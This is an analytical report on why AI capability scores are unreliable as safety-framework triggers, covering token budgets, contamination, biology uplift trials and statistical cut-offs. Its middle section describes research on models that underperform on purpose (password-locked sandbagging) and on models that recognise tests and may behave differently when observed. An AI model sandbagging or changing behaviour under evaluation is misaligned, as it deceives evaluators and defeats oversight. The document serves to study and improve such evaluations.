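| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two large gains are imprecise. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, each worth eight points, and both figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way. The gains on the software tests are small because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two tests by about 25 percent.

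The developer in the earlier example, whose model scored 64 against a cut-off of 70, could not tell from that score which of these tests its quiz resembled. A gain like the one on HealthBench would leave the model at 64, but a gain like the one on Humanity's Last Exam would take it to 76.

Scores on hacking tests rise especially sharply with larger budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

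AISI saw a similar pattern on two simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long chain of steps to complete an attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Getting this gain took no particular skill, so an unskilled attacker with some money could get it too.

Token budgets matter so much because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the tokens models used on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person would need for each. Models used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long ones. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. These long tasks are probably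 the ones that matter most to a developer worried about serious attacks.

The 14-hour estimate needs some caution for the same reason. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that, in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. If the suite had not grown by the time AISI made the 14-hour estimate, the estimate was an extrapolation beyond the longest task. AISI also said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. It keeps the cap and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Anyone who used a number from that trend as a safety cut-off would be using a deliberately low score.

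More tokens do not help on every task, even within one field. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. In cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive test of investigating attacks.

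A very small token budget, however, can make the score almost meaningless. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model passed only 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 tokens, because it reached the limit before writing anything useful. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. The researchers also doubled the limit while leaving the old figure in the instructions, and the model passed all four runs, so the limit itself had held it back rather than the stated figure.

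Raising the token budget often costs little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which any frontier developer can afford. Longer tasks cost much more. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

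Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they ever had in training. He expects this to make dangerous abilities much harder to test for. If he is right, even the developer has no natural upper limit on how much compute per task to use in testing.

### Refusals and further training

Training a model not to refuse can also make it perform worse, so testing a version that rarely refuses may still understate what the original can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests dropped. A developer can check for such a drop by comparing the retrained model with the original on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

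Further training on the task can raise a score much more than prompting does. In *Cyber-Zero*, extra training raised Qwen3-14B's single-try score on hacking challenges from 2.0 to 7.7 percent. That was a small model starting from a very low score, and a frontier model already trained on similar work would probably gain less.

Anyone with an account and a budget can change the prompt, build a scaffold, repeat the attempts or buy more tokens. But removing refusals or retraining the model properly usually requires the weights, which the developer has and most outside testers do not. A thief who stole the weights could try both, so an outside test of an ordinary public version may understate what the thief could do, however much the testers spend.

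### Improvements after release

Other gains appear only later, because the technique hasn't been invented yet or is still too expensive. As token prices fall, small groups can afford work that once required a large company's budget. Testers can't observe these gains before release, no matter how much effort they make, so they have to forecast them.

Two years of long runs show how badly wrong such a forecast can be. METR gave its 2024 scaffolds up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance had levelled off by that limit. AISI says that for a long time a larger budget usually raised costs without raising success, because models lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. It says this changed in November 2025. Testers who had measured the effect of larger budgets before then could reasonably have decided not to correct for it.

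Part of that change came from better models and part from better methods, such as having a model summarise its earlier work. AISI could not say precisely how much each contributed. This matters for a safety framework because if a new method makes an old model more dangerous, the developer's original test understated what that model could do. The original test may have been accurate if the method helps only new models.

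A similar problem arises with successive versions of one model. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Because the developer had changed the model, this is not strictly an elicitation gap. But a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one under the same name also risks relying on an outdated score.

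Few experiments have directly measured how much an unchanged model's score rises over time as elicitation methods improve. METR's 2024 experiment is one of them. Its scaffolds represented about a year of development, and it found a gain of 8 points, which might have been due to chance. Retesting old models with current methods would give better estimates.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

All of these methods assume that the model is doing its best. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could recover the true score when a model underperforms on purpose. One team prepared five models. It had trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm the hidden ability. The other three hid no ability. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

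The second team spent 160 hours studying the five models, using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity. It judged one correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest models. It then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and this time it judged two of the five correctly.

The evaluators were much better at recovering the scores than at identifying which models were underperforming. Training on one correct example of the task brought out the full hidden ability of both underperforming models, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the exercise because the team had run out of time. Neither better prompts nor training on a different task worked reliably.

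The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so it was a poor test of which models were underperforming deliberately. This hardly matters for a score trigger, which should be applied to the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason for a lower one. A 10-point gain in an honest model is an elicitation gap that the testers had missed.

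Training can also raise a model's score by more than the password does. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on a hacking test after training on a single example, but only 13 from the password. Some of the larger gain therefore came from ability that the password did not unlock or that the example taught.

Developers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on this method. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a trained-in password may be easier to correct than one that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. Both underperforming models were built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. The method also needs a correct example, which in this experiment came from a stronger model. A developer testing the world's strongest model would have to get the example from a human expert, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may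 be able or willing to write one.

Sandbagging requires a model to recognise that it is taking a test, and recent models often do. In the system card describing Claude Sonnet 5 and its tests, Anthropic reported that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

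A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more immediate problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model that knows it is being observed may behave better than usual, but its score on a hacking task falls only if it also holds back. Anthropic wrote that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the report overall but was more worried about test awareness, which it thought might have weakened the assessment of whether the model would misbehave.

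Anthropic has been fairly open about these doubts. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage and included a caveat headed "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but acknowledges that it could be wrong about this and that several of the report's other claims would then fail.

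The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim about hidden abilities is probably true for now but objects to the evidence, because it comes from tests that a model with such abilities might recognise. He expects Anthropic to catch deliberate sandbagging sooner or later. He is less confident about models that do worse because they lack motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. The published evidence supports treating sandbagging as a small source of error today, but it is little help in deciding how large a correction to make for the next model.

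### Is the gap regular enough to correct for?

Developers can't correct every score by adding the same amount, because the budget experiments show that the shortfall differs between subjects. The experiments also make it doubtful that the shortfall stays constant across generations of models, because some parts of it are growing while others are shrinking.

Newer models gain more from long runs than older ones do. AISI found that the hacking time horizons of the best models over the previous year grew about 60 percent faster when it estimated them at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. But newer models generally gain less from making several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found this, to varying degrees, on all five tests they ran. On FrontierMath, three recent models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A correction based on last year's models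 would therefore be too small for tasks where long runs help and too large for tasks where separate attempts help.

The gap looks steadier as a ratio than as a number of hours. One recent model's time horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best current models, the rise from 2 hours to 14 is sevenfold. This gives developers some hope of finding a rule of thumb for hacking tests, but there are only two estimates, and the ratio has been increasing because time horizons have grown faster at higher budgets.

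Within a single kind of task, testers can also use the regular relation between token budget and success rate to predict scores at larger budgets. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured about 17 percent, and could have extended the trend to predict roughly 30 percent at 50 million. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent. AISI is developing ways to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones, but considers it an open question whether this works.

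Even without a prediction, testers can tell that a score is too low if it is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score that has levelled off is harder to interpret, because a better scaffold or a different way of dividing the budget might make it rise again.

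Developers can therefore measure much of the gap. They can vary the budget, repeat the attempts, train the model on examples and, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, publish the whole curve instead of a single score. They would have to repeat this for each test and each new generation of models, which is expensive but feasible. They would still have to guess how much other people will improve the model after its release, and the few measurements available are too old and imprecise to support a confident figure.

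## Does a high score show a dangerous capability?

Suppose the developer in the earlier example closes the elicitation gap completely and establishes that its model can answer 73 of the 100 questions about failed laboratory procedures. That still doesn't settle whether the model could enable an amateur to do the laboratory work, which is what the developer wanted to know.

The test's construct validity is in doubt, meaning that it may not measure the right ability. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea from the social sciences to Anthropic's first policy. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic had to infer it from things it could observe, such as test results, and then sort its models into levels. Kasirzadeh argues that such a procedure needs reliability, meaning that different evaluators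 reach the same result, and validity, meaning that the result reflects the real risk. Uneven elicitation mostly damages reliability, but a test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong ability.

AI tests in general have this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. It says the science of evaluating language models is still in its early stages. A developer that borrows a published benchmark for its safety framework therefore can't assume anyone has checked what the benchmark measures.

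### What each kind of test leaves out

Researchers test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon in roughly four ways, listed here from least to most realistic.

| Kind of test | What happens | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge questions | A model answers short questions about biology | Hands-on skill, materials, and any human user |
| Troubleshooting questions | A model diagnoses experiments that have gone wrong | Whether a novice could describe the fault or carry out the advice |
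| On-screen trials | Novices solve problems with or without AI | All physical work |
| Laboratory trials | Novices carry out real procedures on harmless material | Obtaining materials and a laboratory, and years of persistence |

None of them covers intent, which belongs to the user and not to the model.

A high score can mislead even about how well a model does other computer-based work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose the right specialised software for a biological task. Many scored at or near 80 percent when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described realistic design work. Some models refused many of the realistic questions, but those that answered nearly all of them also did noticeably worse.

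Troubleshooting questions are harder to answer from a textbook. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But experts wrote the questions, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which details are relevant.

On-screen trials test how well people do with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and about 17 percent with it. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval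 (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices averaged 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts with only the internet averaged 22 percent. On several tests, however, novices with AI did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25 percent and the best model scored 49 percent. A model's score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a person will do with it.

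AI gave no advantage on one long virology task: novices without it scored 58 percent, and those with it scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of what AI could have contributed. A mistake in the instructions and some model refusals also affected this task. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the paper, the measured benefit of AI depends a good deal on what the comparison group has to find for itself.

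### The large laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use AI as well. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

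The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that block dangerous requests. They also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups.

The tasks used harmless materials to represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling specified pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

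Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6 percent, the interval puts the rate with AI anywhere between about 1.6 and about 17 percent. The trial therefore could not show whether AI made novices much less likely to finish, much more likely, or neither.

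The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured AI slightly. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison they registered in advance.

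The on-screen and laboratory trials used several of the same models, but only the on-screen trial showed a large benefit. Comparing their results doesn't show how large the discrepancy is, because the trials had different participants and definitions of success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing estimates from written, on-screen and laboratory studies. Still, a developer can't use a fourfold improvement on screen to predict what will happen in a laboratory.

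The laboratory trial also differed from a real attempt. The researchers made success easier by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have years.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

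The usual explanation for the laboratory result is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy dish of cells looks like.

The alternative explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right fragments from a list of 17, a purely computational step. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

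Many of those 56 had requested several fragments, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 had used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a method that could work. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, since the people who got the computational step right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

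What held participants back matters to anyone who sets a threshold by test scores. If the main obstacle was poor manual skill, a model could become much better at answering questions without becoming much more dangerous. If it was bad advice from the model, newer models could fix that by giving better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

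How long practical skills take to learn also matters. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells. But so few finished all three tasks that the whole sequence was evidently much harder.

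Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can do, but building a bomb is different from making a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

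### The trial Anthropic supported

On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it almost certainly meant this one. The paper thanks four Anthropic employees for help with the study's design and operation, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study.

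The trial's result was ambiguous partly because the models it tested were out of date. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, according to METR, which published reflections by one of the people who ran the trial. The wide confidence interval would have left the result ambiguous even if no new model had appeared. Testing the same models with several times as many participants could have removed that uncertainty, but the result would still have been out of date.

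Negative findings about AI tend to become outdated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44 percent as expired and another 34 percent as weakened. Most of the expired findings described failures that no longer occur in newer models. The laboratory trial was not among the 50, but its finding that the models often gave bad advice also describes a failure.

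### Smaller and later trials

Earlier trials were too small to settle much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them in a table. A 2024 exercise in which 15 teams worked with or without AI found no significant benefit. In 2025, a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants found no evidence of a benefit, while the results of a pilot with ten participants favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to confirm a benefit. The table also lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. Anthropic's trials of this kind concerned acquiring biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues say the trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

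A more recent trial shows how little a quick study before release can establish. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Some used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and others used a rival model, Kimi K3. A rubric listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain. The comparison was meant to show how much danger Beam would add to what was already available, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

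Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. No one appears to have published a trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's yet.

Even a clear laboratory result would not be enough for a developer to estimate harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a survey of biology experts and people with strong forecasting records. They had expected 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it to complete the core tasks, so the actual result surprised them. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They expected risk to rise much less than laboratory skill, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive.

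### When every model passes

A test that is easier than the dangerous task can show that a model is safe, as long as some models still fail it. For years developers relied on this in biology, where models did worse than experts on the standard tests. METR notes that companies could use these results to help rule out serious risk. By 2025 models were beating experts on most of those tests, often within months of a test's publication.

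When a test is saturated, a developer loses information about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Before saturation, every dangerous model would pass the test, and so would 20 percent of harmless ones. Failing would rule out the danger, while passing would raise the chance to about 36 percent (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20)), which is a good reason to investigate.

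Now suppose that models have improved and 95 percent of harmless ones also pass. A fail would still rule out the danger, but almost no model fails. A pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. The developer can no longer argue that the risk is low, but has almost no new evidence that it is high. This is how Anthropic reached its "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Adding more quizzes of the same difficulty would not help, because the model would pass those too.

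Hacking tests are more valid in one respect, because the model carries out the attack itself, but they also become less informative as models improve. By May 2026, the best models, given enough tokens, succeeded so often on the UK AI Security Institute's tasks that the institute could not estimate the limits of their abilities. Few of those tasks would have taken a human expert a full working day, so success on nearly all of them would have shown little about whether a model could carry out attacks that take weeks.

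### Leaked questions

*Contamination* makes a high score even harder to interpret. It occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. The model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out.

A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where participants could find only a few questions, the researchers asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. A model with a web browser could find the same pages, and a model trained on those pages would not need to look them up.

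Contamination raises scores and weak elicitation lowers them, but a developer can't expect the two errors to cancel out, because they affect different questions and nobody knows the size of either. For a score trigger, contamination mainly causes false alarms. It also shortens a test's useful life, because models that have memorised the answers can pass without having the ability.

Testers can avoid the problem of memorisation by using unpublished material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test that asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. No model could have memorised these results, but the test is small, and the results will stay secret only until the academics publish them.

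### Why replacements arrive late

A better test takes a long time to build and is soon out of date. Setting up the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial's last laboratory session was in August 2025, the paper came out in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' mistakes came out that November.

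Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Testers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but that advantage is much smaller if models beat the experts within months.

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, and using them to check what the quick tests' results mean. If a trial showed that a developer's safeguards were too weak, the developer could strengthen them on a model already in use. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. It would also be a bad plan if even a few months of inadequate safeguards could lead to a catastrophe.

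New quick tests keep appearing. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI thought that existing tests, built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers, might miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. Using raw data should make the test more like real laboratory work. But to use it as a trigger, a developer would still need something like another laboratory trial to find out which score, if any, corresponds to dangerous help to a novice.

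### A poor measure can still give early warning

Defenders of score triggers can accept nearly all of this. Burnt toast sets off smoke alarms, but people keep them because dangerous fires rarely start without smoke. A biology quiz could work the same way if no model becomes dangerous without first getting a high score. The trigger would then produce false alarms but no misses, so its low validity would be expensive and inconvenient for the developer but would not reduce safety.

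The trials fit this argument fairly well. Models scored above experts on troubleshooting questions before anyone had shown that they gave novices much practical help, so a trigger based on those scores would have gone off early. The 2024 exercise with weaker models found no significant benefit either. But researchers have tested only a few generations of models with human participants, and most of the trials were too small to detect a moderate effect. The trials therefore can't show that a low-scoring model is always harmless.

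A high quiz score can also justify starting work on safeguards, even if it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. METR's post distinguishes when a developer should start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Filters against dangerous biology requests probably took months to develop, and using them early lets a developer find faults and block fewer harmless questions. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends a larger safety margin at the higher levels until better tests exist, with the developer required to prove that its model is safe.

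The argument fails if a model can be dangerous and still score low. The most obvious cause is weak elicitation, but a person and a model together may also do better than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found this on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model on its own scored 21 percent. This is weak evidence because some participants had found questions from that test online, but it does show why a developer should not treat the model's own score as an upper limit.

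A test can also be designed around the wrong user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a lone amateur gains mainly information from AI and remains limited by practical skill, while an organised group can combine the same information with its members' skills and equipment. A modest improvement could matter more to a well-equipped team than a large one would to an amateur, so a cut-off set for amateurs might be too high for the team.

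Even where high scores always come before danger, a test is useful as an alarm only once. When every new model passes, a developer can't use the test to judge whether the next model needs stronger safeguards than the last. The developer then needs a harder test for a more serious threshold, such as the ability to help experts design something new. According to METR's post, such trials are likely to be substantially harder to run than the novice trial, because expert teams are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

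## How should a trigger be set when the measurement is unreliable?

A developer can still choose a cut-off for an unreliable test if it decides how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss. To translate that decision into a score, it needs to know which way the test tends to err and by how much.

### Which way the errors run

The elicitation gap can only make a score too low. The developer's model answered 73 of 100 questions, above the cut-off of 70, and a better scaffold could only have raised the score. Doubts about elicitation are therefore no reason to disregard the 73, though they are a reason to distrust the 64 that the same model scored when less effort went into elicitation.

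A rule that requires safeguards at scores of 70 or above also lets the developer proceed without them at lower scores, and weak elicitation undermines only that permission. Anthropic's 2023 rule and OpenAI's 2025 framework both let a developer proceed on the basis of a low score.

Contamination has the opposite effect, while poor validity can make either a high score or a low one doubtful.

| Source of error | Usual mistake | Which score it makes doubtful |
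| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak elicitation, or sandbagging | Miss | A low one |
| Contamination | False alarm | A high one |
| Test easier than the dangerous task | False alarm | A high one |
| Test that leaves out a dangerous ability | Miss | A low one |
| Luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers | Either | Any score near the cut-off |

### The noise in a 50-task test

Luck is the only one of these errors with a standard formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole set. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share passed and n is the number of tasks.

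A model that passes half of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 64 percent. If the cut-off on such a test is 70 percent, a model that would pass 60 percent of the full set from which the tasks are drawn reaches the cut-off in about one run in ten, and a model that would pass 76 percent falls short in about one run in eight.

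Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. Repeating the same tasks would help less. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates are spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, four attempts at each task would reduce the standard error from 7.1 points to 5.0. More attempts could not reduce it below 4.1, because the testers might still have picked unusually easy or hard tasks.

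The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. If 50 hacking tasks were split evenly across ten servers, and a model always passed or failed all five tasks on a server, the test would give only as much information as ten independent tasks, and the standard error would be 16 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The worst case is a model that fails every task, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model with a 5 percent chance of passing each task would fail all the tasks in a 50-task test about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

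A rule that compares a new model with its predecessor has to allow for noise in both scores. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software to account for such noise, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Testers can remove most of the sampling error by using more tasks. With 5,000 independent tasks, the standard error would be 0.7 points, but the elicitation gap would be just as large.

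### How likely must danger be?

Let p now stand for the probability that a model is dangerous, given its score and everything known about the test. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the developer responds, it wastes F whenever the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Responding is at least as good when (1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to

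p ≥ F/(F + M).

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond once the chance that a model is dangerous reaches 10 percent. This means it will often respond to models that are probably harmless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

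Pauker and Kassirer introduced the rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If H is the harm from a false alarm and B the harm from a miss, the two formulas are the same.

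As the medical version shows, M is the damage that the response would have prevented, minus the cost of the response, rather than all the damage a dangerous model could do. If filters would stop only half the attacks, M is much smaller, and the developer should want stronger evidence before adding them. Elkan warns that it is easy to make the mistake of measuring losses from different baselines. For instance, a developer that counts lost sales as part of the harm from a false alarm must subtract them from the harm from a miss, because it would also have lost those sales by responding to the dangerous model.

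### A worked example

Suppose danger begins at a true ability of 60 on some test, where "true ability" means the score that the best realistic effort would obtain. Testers' scores are 8 points below true ability on average. If the gap were always exactly 8, the cut-off would be 52, however harmful a missed danger or a false alarm would be.

But the gap varies. Suppose it is normally distributed with an average of 8 points and a standard deviation of 5, so that about two thirds of gaps lie between 3 and 13. A model is dangerous if its score plus its gap exceeds 60. If the ratio of F to M is 1 to 9, the developer responds when the chance of this is at least 10 percent. The gap has a 10 percent chance of being more than 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so the developer should allow for a gap of 8 + 1.28 × 5, or 14.4 points. The cut-off is therefore 60 − 14.4, or 45.6. If the standard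 deviation is 10, the allowance grows to 20.8 points and the cut-off falls to 39.2.

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Respond when the chance of danger reaches | Cut-off, standard deviation 5 | Cut-off, standard deviation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 40.4 | 28.7 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 58.4 | 64.8 |

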